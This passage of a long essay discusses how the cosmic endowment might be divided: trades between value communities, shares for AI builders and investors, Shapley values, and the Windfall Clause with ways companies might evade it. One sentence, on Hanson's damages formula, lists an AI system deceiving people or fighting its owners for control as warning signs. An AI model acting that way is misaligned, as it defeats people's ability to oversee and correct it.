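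0.9*h* + 0.1*d*.

The quantity group's utility is its fraction of all 20 billion galaxies. This is almost exactly 1 − *d*, because only one in 360 million of those galaxies is in the Local Group.

| Division | Home group | Quantity group |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of both regions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Home group takes only the Local Group | 0.90 | Almost 1 |
| Home group takes the Local Group and a tenth of the rest | 0.91 | 0.90 |

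Either swap is better for both groups than splitting each region evenly. Utilities are comparable only within a group, since Ord sees no clear way to average gains across moral views. The groups would still have to bargain over *d*, because any value from zero to just under a half is better for both than the even split.

A small minority could gain even more. If the home group had only 1% of the people, it would get 1% of each region by default, for a utility of 0.01. It could offer to trade its 200 million distant galaxies for the other 99% of the Local Group, about 54 galaxies. Its utility would rise to 0.9, and the quantity group would gain nearly 200 million galaxies. A ban on selling shares for money needn't prevent such a swap.

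The gains depend on the groups wanting different things. If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible and don't value each other's projects, whatever one gains the other loses. Sometimes they could share a project instead. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society that is 80% as good as possible by each standard, which is better for both than getting half the galaxies each. Forethought thinks such overlap is unlikely between groups that each want every galaxy used in one exact way.

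The Milky Way would be the hardest thing to trade, because everyone lives there and many groups may want it. When only one side can have its way, Ord suggests holding a lottery or having the winner compensate the loser, perhaps with a billion distant galaxies. But people who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate their attachment to the Milky Way. Ord sees a similar danger on Earth, where someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay them to stop.

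It also matters whether a bargain is complete once the parties sign. They can swap titles to galaxies in a single step, but a promise to treat digital minds well in a distant galaxy would have to last for billions of years, with nobody nearby to check. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. Deals about conduct would depend heavily on such contracts, much more than simple swaps would.

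### Large shares for dogmatic groups

The dispute over whether *AI 2040* should leave fanatics free to run their own galaxies also applies to value communities. The objector mentioned that about a quarter of humanity is Muslim, which proves little because most members of any large religion aren't fanatics. In later comments on the AI Futures Project's proposal, the objector made a better argument, answering the case for mutual tolerance by pointing out that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan had been terrible for Afghan women. The objector also expected strict beliefs to last because fundamentalists often teach their followers never to question their faith.

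The plan's defenders thought that few believers would deliberately freeze their beliefs, and that even those who did would probably create something beautiful over a billion years. Afghanistan is a reason to protect people inside each community, and a division could include such protections. One defender suggested a guaranteed right to leave.

Fighting over the whole universe would be a poor alternative. In Tullock's model, four equal blocs could each expect a net gain of only a sixteenth of the prize, compared with a quarter from an equal division. The blocs also couldn't be sure that the winner would be better than the fanatics. Yudkowsky asks what al-Qaeda programmers would advise an atheist who was building a superintelligence. They couldn't persuade the atheist to follow the Qur'an, so they might recommend taking everyone's wishes into account, and he thinks both sides should follow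 that advice. The objector would rather hand the decision to a well-aligned superintelligence, but concedes that this is politically harder and that living people might first need a promise of part of the universe.

Tolerance needs limits, so the rules against torture and slavery must bind every community, however sincerely its members object. Arbital considers a bargain in which, if talks fail, a lottery picks one person to rule everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The others' expected result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire universe in exchange for agreeing. Giving the same people 1% of the galaxies and complete freedom would produce the same total of −0.01 for anyone who cared about victims everywhere.

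### What each unit does best

Individuals are the best unit for recording claims. Counting individuals gives nobody a reason to redraw borders or split a church to get a larger share, and it lets children, doubters and people of mixed values keep a share that no group can confiscate. The main weakness is that people could gain more shares by making copies of themselves, but weighting communities by membership would have the same problem.

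Nations are better than value communities at negotiating the division and at enforcing it while enforcement is still possible. A value community has no army or courts, and its members may live in a hundred countries.

Communities are best at deciding what to do with the galaxies. If slow probes meant that dozens of people had to share each galaxy, people would probably prefer to share with others who want the same things. A community can also plan projects too large for one owner and arrange swaps like the one between the home and quantity groups. Members could lend the community their shares for these purposes after a waiting period long enough to think about what they wanted. If they changed their minds before the probes launched, they could take their shares elsewhere.

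## Shares for those who build and fund AI

Equal shares give nothing extra to the people whose work and money make settling space possible. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to reward them that is close to how things already work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. The paper is about who should own the companies that build AGI, but the owners of those companies could also come to own the galaxies.

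### A company that anyone may invest in

In this model, one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to investors around the world. Buyers could include individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, perhaps with each country limited to 20%. Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has a thousand, and holders of all three receive profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the other classes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Founders who held one Class C share for every thousand Class A shares would have half the votes and about 0.1% of the profits.

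The host government, probably the United States, would keep its power to regulate, so it could still ban a dangerous product, halt development or tax profits. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could put data centres in several countries. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys and design its American data centres to stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages.

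Bostrom argues that owning AI through shares would be fairer than an American government project, and compares the two by their Gini coefficients. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). For share ownership worldwide, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92.

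This comparison gives little information about the largest owners. If an American project acquired all 20 billion galaxies and divided them equally among 340 million citizens, each would get about 59, and nobody would have more. Under worldwide shareholding, many more people would own something, but the richest investors could own millions of galaxies each. An equal division among everyone on Earth would have a coefficient of 0.

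### Why not a new world body

Bostrom grants that a project run by the United Nations might include more people, but doubts that people who now hold power or money would agree to it. International organisations tend to be slow, and staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. A company can start under existing law and raise its own money. It also gives influential people in many countries a reason to defend its property, because they own part of it.

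He adds that American law protects property better than it protects treaty partners. Britain helped build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, even from foreigners.

That protection is worth less for galaxies than for ordinary assets. One of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking, and the Sioux were awarded $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. A court might likewise offer an AI company's shareholders cash for a lost galaxy. The shareholders' claim would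 also be no better than the company's, and under the usual reading of the Outer Space Treaty, a company can't own a galaxy.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a tentative case for developing AGI through an international project rather than regulated private companies. Such a project is more likely to leave the world with a single developer, which could reduce racing and allow more time for safety. Forethought concedes that having a single developer would also make abuse of power more likely.

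Bostrom intends his model for the years before superintelligence and expects people to need new institutions afterwards. Shareholders who own the most productive companies when superintelligence arrives will be in a strong position to claim the universe, though Bostrom doesn't argue that shareholders should own it.

### A real flotation

In November 2026 Anthropic became a public company. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Seven chip and technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

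*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the offering valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, so the public bought about 6% of it. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and choose three of the seven directors, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake chooses the other four. The prospectus warns ordinary shareholders that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. The shares held by the chip and technology companies have no votes.

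Ordinary people got less of Anthropic than they might have. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, reported in October that individuals might receive up to a fifth of the offering. Small investors in Europe ended up with about 9.7 million shares, or 0.05% of the company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, points out that more people will own some of it through index funds and pension plans. But they will pay the market price, and the shares opened at $111.50, a third above what the first buyers paid.

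Anthropic's flotation fits Bostrom's model in that foreigners could invest, but he wanted votes as well as profits to be widely spread. Votes would matter a great deal if the company ever held cosmic resources, because Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, and shareholders without a say can't make a company hand out what it owns.

### How shares could turn into galaxies

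The most direct route would be for one company to acquire the whole endowment and divide it among its shareholders. A company worth $1.5 trillion with shares priced at $83 has about 18 billion shares, so each share would bring slightly more than one galaxy. At the earlier estimates of $250 to $25,000 per galaxy, a share would be worth buying for the galaxy alone if this outcome had a 30% chance, using the low estimate, or a 0.3% chance, using the high one. Later share issues would reduce what each holder got.

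Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) describes a slower route that doesn't need a single winner. They argue that machines have so far needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate machines, each new one earns less and wages rise. This has kept the owners' share of national income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. Once robots can do all the work, an extra robot no longer needs an extra worker, and the owners' share rises towards 100%.

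Small differences in saving then compound with nothing to offset them. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year, and after a century the first is about 1,100 times as rich. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything will go to those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk, and to their heirs. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies.

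If people claimed the galaxies after ten years of such growth, the thriftier family would be only twice as rich as the other, so the division would mostly reflect what people owned when AI arrived. A late division would favour patient savers.

Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for firms to go public, so that small investors can earn the same returns as large ones, and they regard Bostrom's model as an extreme case of this. But even if everyone earned the same returns and saved at the same rate, they expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, far above the highest on record for any country, 0.63. Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because owners could otherwise move their robots to wherever taxes were lowest, including outer space.

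Dos Capital, a reply to Trammell and Patel, accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but doubts that humans would remain the owners. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they will invest better than people and can wait longer, so by Trammell and Patel's own logic they should end up with nearly everything. Politics might also matter more than saving. Voters who still controlled the government would probably tax extreme fortunes, and if they had lost control, whoever had taken over would decide who got what. The objection about AI ownership is stronger, because Trammell and Patel already assume that AI gives the investment advice, and their forecast also assumes that these AI advisers never become owners.

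### What present wealth would buy

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars people would get if shares were proportional to their present wealth. The table gives the results in galaxies of 100 billion stars each. The last two rows are included in the group above them.

| Net worth | Who is in the group | Galaxies per person | Stars per person if people settle only the Milky Way |
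|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of people | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 190,000 | 930,000 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | 5 million | 25 million |

An equal division would give everyone 2.5 galaxies, so about 82% of people would get less under this rule. People in the poorest group would still get about 3 billion stars each on average. If humanity never left the Milky Way, though, every six of them would share one star. Anyone who owed more than they owned would presumably get nothing, and Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

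Present wealth is a poor measure of what someone did to make settlement possible. If shares were based on wealth, an heir to a shampoo fortune would get more than nearly every AI engineer. Ownership of AI companies is a closer measure, but using it would probably leave the galaxies in even fewer hands. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares that Americans hold in public companies, while the poorest half own 1%. The average household in the top 1% therefore owns 2,700 times as much as the average household in the poorest half.

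### Rewards for raising the risk

A commenter on Bostrom's paper says they turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they feared that another AI company would make human extinction more likely. Ignoring dilution from later share issues, $10,000 invested then would have become about $15 million by the time the company went public. The commenter objects that Bostrom's model would legitimise giving founders and early investors extra influence over the universe for having made things worse. A rule based on shares would reward people who saw no danger or didn't mind it, while giving nothing to those who stayed out for everyone's sake.

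One answer in the same discussion is that the investors followed the rules of the time, and that a society should be slow to confiscate what people earned under its own rules. It could show disapproval by withholding praise. Governments could also add a higher tax bracket, such as an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, without abandoning the model. This is a reasonable defence of the investors' profits, but a much weaker defence of a claim to galaxies, since no rule ever entitled them to any.

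Another answer is to make companies pay for the harm they do. The discussion cites a formula from the economist Robin Hanson, under which a company would owe damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and society chooses the values of *M* and *F*. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI system that deceived people or fought its owners for control. If *H* and *M* were each $1 billion, *F* was 2 and five signs were present, the company would owe $64 billion. The company might have to carry insurance, since it could owe more than it had. The formula could make companies careful after a near miss, but nobody could collect damages for extinction.

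Charging for the risk itself would cover those cases too. Suppose a company raises everyone's chance of dying by 1%, and the law values a life at a modest $1 million. The expected harm to 8 billion people is $80 trillion, more than fifty times Anthropic's value when it went public. Even a risk of one in 5,000 would cost more than the company was worth. A company could fairly ask for credit if its AI also saved lives, or if a more reckless rival would have taken its place. Both claims are plausible, but someone other than the company should judge them.

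Other commenters would pay early staff only a salary, or greatly dilute the first shareholders. Founders might agree to give up some of their power if their rivals did the same. The person who proposed the salary rule worried that people paid this way would still have enough power to be rich in practice.

### How much a lab adds

Suppose that nobody had taken any improper risks. Builders might then say that they deserve the gains because nobody would have had them otherwise. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to test a claim like this. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time, and write down how much each adds on arrival. Then average each contributor's figure over every possible order of joining. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can produce by itself, and *S* is whoever has joined before contributor *i*, then

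*i*'s share = the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*).

Suppose settling the galaxies takes a lab, a chip maker and the public's data (the writing and pictures that AI learns from). They produce no value until all three have joined, so the last to join adds the whole value. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3.

Now add a second lab that is just as good. There are 24 orders. A lab adds something only if the chips and data are already there and the other lab isn't, which happens in two of them. So each lab gets 2/24, or 1/12. The chip maker and the public share the rest equally and get 5/12 each. With *n* interchangeable labs, each lab's share is

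2 / (*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

| Labs | Each lab | All labs together | Chip maker | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

The labs' share shrinks quickly because each lab can replace the others. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has usually gone to the owners of whatever is used alongside it, not to its developers. Railways, for example, did more for people who shipped goods than for rail engineers. Chip makers now own part of Anthropic, but they paid for their shares, and the public received none for its data.

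The Shapley value is a good argument against a lab that claims the whole prize, but it can't determine anyone's share by itself. If the two labs merged, their joint share would double from 1/6 to 1/3, even though they had built nothing new. In one version of Bostrom's model, a single company buys up its competitors. A second chip maker would cut the first one's share. The public gets 5/12 only if it acts as one body, because a lab could easily do without any one person's writing.

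The result also depends on whose permission the project needs. If everyone jointly owns the unclaimed world, as Cohen suggests they might, settlement would need the consent of all 8 billion people. Each person would then be an essential contributor, and the lab and the chip maker would each get the same share as any other participant, about 2.5 galaxies. The calculation supports an equal division in this case only because it assumes joint ownership.

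### What speed and safety are worth

If others would have done a lab's work soon afterwards, counting the lab as essential is generous, because it contributed only the time it saved. The endowment shrinks so slowly that bringing settlement forward by ten years would save only about 30 of 20 billion galaxies. The lab might also save many lives on Earth by curing diseases sooner, and people might well think it deserved a fortune for that, but this is a reason to pay it in money rather than galaxies.

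Safety has a far larger effect. If human extinction would leave the endowment unused, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 200 million galaxies on average. Counting only galaxies, the ten-year gain in speed wouldn't justify adding even a one-in-600-million extinction risk. So a reward for contribution should go mainly to whoever made AI safer, including people outside the companies who campaigned for caution or found faults in the systems. But this contribution is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the disasters that didn't happen.

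People who buy existing shares on the stock market have an even weaker claim, because their money goes to the previous owner and adds nothing to the company's budget. For this reason, a commenter on Bostrom's paper recommends that governments buy existing shares, which would let them own part of the AI industry without speeding it up. This is a sensible way to spread ownership, but it doesn't entitle the buyer to a reward for helping to build AI.

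### Inherited knowledge and luck

The builders of AI also depend on earlier work, including calculus, the transistor and centuries of writing. If the people behind that work counted as essential contributors, the labs' share would shrink again. Most of those people are dead, and on Steiner and Vallentyne's view of inheritance, their claims would return to the common pool. A lab could reply that everyone had access to the same mathematics but only a few people made AI with it. That entitles those few to a reward for what they added, but not to the earlier contributors' share.

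Luck weakens the claim further. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large part of the future to take unusual risks, even though they will probably go bust, because they have no other hope of catching up with the rich. Suppose a hundred investors follow this advice, each backing a different start-up after equally careful research, and only one start-up succeeds. Only the investor who backed it would own galaxies, but all hundred made the same effort and took the same risk. If effort and risk are what earn a reward, all hundred have earned it.

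Investors could depend less on luck by buying a little of every company, as Bostrom suggests. Founders can't do this as easily, because they have to put their time into one company. Nobody can diversify away the luck of being born near a good university or at the right time to work on AI.

### Whether a fair reward grows with the universe

A reward for effort, sacrifice and skill shouldn't depend on how many galaxies can be reached, because an AI lab does the same work either way. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light could reach about 170 times as many galaxies as probes that coast at half that speed. If builders deserve a fixed percentage of the reachable galaxies, the same builders deserve about 170 times as much with the faster probes, even if somebody else invents the engine. And if dark energy stopped accelerating the expansion of space, there would be no limit to what they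 deserved.

The best argument on the other side is that contribution depends on the result. Someone who saves a thousand lives has done more good than someone who saves one with the same effort. Maritime salvage law reflects both views. When a crew rescues a ship, its reward depends partly on the value of what it saved, but also on the crew's skill, the danger and the time spent. The reward can't exceed the value of the rescued property, and the owners normally keep most of that value.

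A similar rule for galaxies could set aside 1% of them to be shared among everyone who helped build AI or make it safe. An ordinary share would fall from 2.5 galaxies to 2.475. If 100,000 people qualified, they would get an average of 2,000 galaxies each. That is surely enough for people who began the work without expecting any.

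## The Windfall Clause, a promise made in advance

A rule that gives builders 1% of the galaxies only works if somebody can make them give up the other 99%. That would be hard once a company was able to take everything. It might be easier to get a promise from the company beforehand, while it still seems unlikely that the company will ever have to give anything up.

Bostrom suggested this kind of promise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, and in keeping with widely shared ideals. A company could honour the principle by keeping its profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and dividing the rest equally among everyone on Earth. Bostrom thought states could make a similar promise, for example to share any output above 90% of the world's total.

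In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues turn the idea into a contract. An AI company would sign it with a distributor, a body that would receive the company's payments and use them for the public. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe had described the project as serving Bostrom's principle.

### What a company would owe

The payment depends on the company's yearly profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with brackets like those of an income tax. The company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

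Take world product as $120 trillion, a round figure close to its present size. A company that earned 5% of it would have a profit of $6 trillion and would owe

- nothing on the first $120 billion,
- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion,
- 20% of the remaining $4.8 trillion, or $960 billion.

The total is $970.8 billion, or 16.2% of the profit. The table gives the results for other companies. Its last column shows the payment divided among 8.2 billion people.

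| Profit as a part of world product | Profit | Payment | Part of profit paid | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | None | 0% | None |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% | $31 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% | $118 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% | $265 |
| 50% | $60 trillion | $26 trillion | 43.6% | $3,200 |

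A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it never gains by earning less. But this is far less generous than Bostrom's version. With his trillion-dollar ceiling, the company that earned $6 trillion would hand over $5 trillion, or about $610 per person.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. They found no company that had ever reached the 20% bracket.

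### Why a company might sign early

The promise costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely and decades away. Suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. One forecast puts world product at $268 trillion by then, in which case the company would owe $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues discount future payments by 10% a year, roughly what internet companies pay to raise capital. At that rate, paying for ever has a present cost of $65 billion, and a 1% chance of having to pay has an expected cost of $649 million.

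*The Windfall Clause* compares the promise's $649 million cost with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The comparison makes the promise look more expensive than it is, because the $649 million covers the whole commitment and Gilead's figure covers only one year.

Waiting makes the promise much more expensive. If the same windfall were five years away and had a 50% chance of happening, the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider the project urgent.

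In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about its conduct, and governments might be less inclined to seize it. The second motive has a precedent. In 1946, Union Minière, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits.

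Signing could also make the race to build AI safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, adapt a model in which companies can go faster by taking less care. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Let *e* be how bad a company considers a rival's victory, as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. If every company knows the others' strength and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A clause that gives away a fraction *τ* of the prize multiplies *e* by

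(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*),

where *d* is how bad companies consider the donations on the same scale.

If *e* is 0.8 and Δ is 0.2, the chance of avoiding disaster is 25%. If the companies pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, the chance rises to 45%. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.4, because the lower risk of disaster outweighs the donation. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing even after a leader has emerged. O'Keefe and colleagues are more pessimistic about late signing because they count only the payments.

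The result depends on companies caring where the money goes. If they think a donated dollar is worth nothing, *d* is 1, the fraction above is also 1, and the clause makes no company more careful. A pledge of 16.2%, as in the $6 trillion example, would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only from 25% to 29%. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. They suggest a contract that binds nobody until every competitor has joined, to deal with companies that would rather let others sign.

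### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an American company have to act in its interest, and giving away a trillion dollars doesn't obviously do that. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state. Its courts usually defer to directors who make donations, since goodwill can benefit a company, but they require gifts to be reasonable. The courts use the tax rules as a guide, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Donations under the clause would exceed that limit once profits reached 2% of world product.

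A court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013. That sum would have been absurd pay from a small company, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

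Shareholders would have about three years after signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period. This is a good defence for directors who sign early, but a much weaker one for those who sign when the expected cost is already $1.4 trillion, because they would have to point to benefits of a similar size.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three organizations that could distribute the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and pollution. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries, and could invest part of it for people born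 later.

The case for experts is strong when the windfall is money, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite estimates that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than handing out cash. The case is much weaker for galaxies, because people disagree about what galaxies should be used for and no expert can settle that for them. The trust, which is closest to an equal per-capita share, would suit space better.

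The company's own leaders shouldn't choose the recipients. A participant in the forum discussion *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* calls it obviously bad to let the chief executive direct the money personally. One reason, suggested by Bova and colleagues' model, is that rivals would see donations the winner controls as much like the winner's own profit, so they would race just as hard to avoid losing.

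Taxing the windfall would be simpler. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to this, and would let a fair global tax replace the clause. But a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the company is based, and a company can sign a contract without waiting for a parliament to act.

### Ways to avoid paying

A company could try to move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group, wherever it earns them. That should work against the simplest schemes.

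Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Yelizarova says in *The Missing Institution* that the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. If the company with $6 trillion to spare spends $5 trillion of it on research, its reported profit falls to $1 trillion and its payment from $971 billion to $8.8 billion. The company hasn't cheated, and the research may make it more powerful than the cash would have.

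A company that had signed could also sell its AI to one that hadn't. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so directors would have no reason to accept less than the AI was worth. Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes a way around this. A majority shareholder realises that one division is about to produce a windfall, though few outsiders believe it. The shareholder has the company sell the division to another firm for shares in that firm, which the company then passes to its own shareholders. They don't mind a low price because they now own part of the buyer.

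Bridge, who was a law student at the time, doubts that an English court would remedy this. Courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if they consider it "remote speculation", and a judge might well take that view of a claim that one division will soon earn 1% of world product. A court also won't order the company to keep its promise if that means breaking a contract with a good-faith buyer. Breaking the promise may therefore be cheaper than keeping it. Bridge's best solution is for the company to promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to enforce the delivery of something that money can't replace.

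In a 2020 critique posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argues that a company with $11 trillion in profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year, while he treats $10 million as an extremely high budget for drafting it. The $10 trillion figure matches Bostrom's version, which takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative brackets, the company would owe just under $2 trillion, which is still about 200,000 times the drafting budget. One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually makes little difference. This is probably true in a fair court, but the company could also spend the money on changing the law.

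All these objections assume that courts still have power over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor part ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help in a lawsuit, but they wouldn't make the company obey the verdict if it had become more powerful than the state that issued it. Bostrom suggests data centres that stop working unless several countries keep sending signed messages. This would be more useful here because it doesn't rely on a judge.

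### A company that takes galaxies and sells nothing

The clause measures profit, which O'Keefe and colleagues define as income before income tax. A company that sent probes to every reachable galaxy might have no income from them at all. Its machines would use the starlight locally to run computers or build settlements, without selling anything. Its accounts would show only the cost of the launches, so the company could take the whole cosmic endowment, report a loss and owe nothing under the clause.

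Pricing the galaxies would cause a different problem, because the company would naturally argue for a low price. At the earlier estimates of $250 to $25,000 each, 20 billion galaxies are worth between $5 trillion and $500 trillion. If the clause treated this as one year's profit, the company would owe 15% of the value at the low price and 49% at the high one.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention two other measures, but both have weaknesses. The first uses the company's stock market value, which could rise long before a galaxy produced anything. However, the share price would reflect the galaxies only if investors expected to benefit from them, and the company could leave the stock market before it launched. The second gives the distributor shares, but without votes, so the distributor would have no more power than an ordinary Anthropic shareholder to make the company hand out what it held.

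The Windfall Clause report notes that a signatory that isn't a company would need a unit other than profit. A clause for space could use galaxies, but it would also need different rates. If the report's illustrative brackets applied to fractions of the endowment, a company that took everything would owe 47% of it. Each person on Earth would get about 1.1 galaxies, and the company would keep more than 10 billion. Bostrom's ceiling works much better. If the company kept 1%, it would have 200 million galaxies and everyone else would have about 2.4 each.

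A redrafted clause might require the company to sort its targets into a hundred lots of equal value before any launch beyond the solar system. A trust for all living people would choose 99 of them, and the company would keep the last. As with the seabed sites, letting the trust choose would give the company a reason to make the lots equal. The duty would also bind anyone who bought the company's technology, and any machines its probes built.

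The trust would have to receive control of its probes before they left, since it could never collect from most galaxies afterwards. The company would also have to promise not to claim or use anything outside its own lot, because under present law it probably can't own a galaxy and so couldn't simply transfer titles. A government might still reasonably refuse to endorse the clause, on the ground that this would concede the company's right to the last lot.

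### From a clause to a trust

The proposal for a trust has since become an organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the organisation's aim as a social safety net for everyone in the world if AI takes people's jobs. In the talk *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, describes assets that would belong to all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people.

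Yelizarova would not rely on voluntary profit-sharing alone, and her essay also considers taxes and ownership stakes in AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers. A stake is harder to evade than a share of profits, but the trust would need to get it before anyone knew which companies would win. She also contrasts Alaska's fund with that of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, usually $1,000 to $2,000, but the state can cut it when money is short. The Eastern Band pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino profits, and tribal law protects their right to the money. Beneficiaries of a trust that held galaxies would need similar legal protection, because they couldn't vote out the people who controlled the probes.

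*The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) tries to revive the clause as a permanent public royalty on AI. Valenti, a product manager, says in a forum post about the plan that the original clause has mostly gone unused, and wants payments that can start now rather than after a windfall. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a state-run alternative, a sovereign wealth fund for AI, which Schena (2026) discusses in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*.

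O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a fund like this, which would give everyone dividends and votes that they couldn't sell. They thought it would cost companies more than the clause and meet more resistance, because it would take effect immediately. For space, the votes might justify these drawbacks by giving the public a say over the probes before the company launched them.

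## What AI companies have promised to share

The Windfall Clause has mostly gone unused, but several AI companies and their owners have made promises of their own. Most of these promises are to give away shares in a company rather than part of its profits. A shareholder could receive some of whatever the company takes in space, but only if the people who control the company decide to distribute it.

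### OpenAI's cap and the stake that replaced it

OpenAI made the first large promise. In 2019 the nonprofit laboratory needed more money than donors would provide, so it set up a company that could take money from investors. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Any returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

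OpenAI removed the cap on investors' gains when it restructured in October 2025, before it had ever made an annual profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

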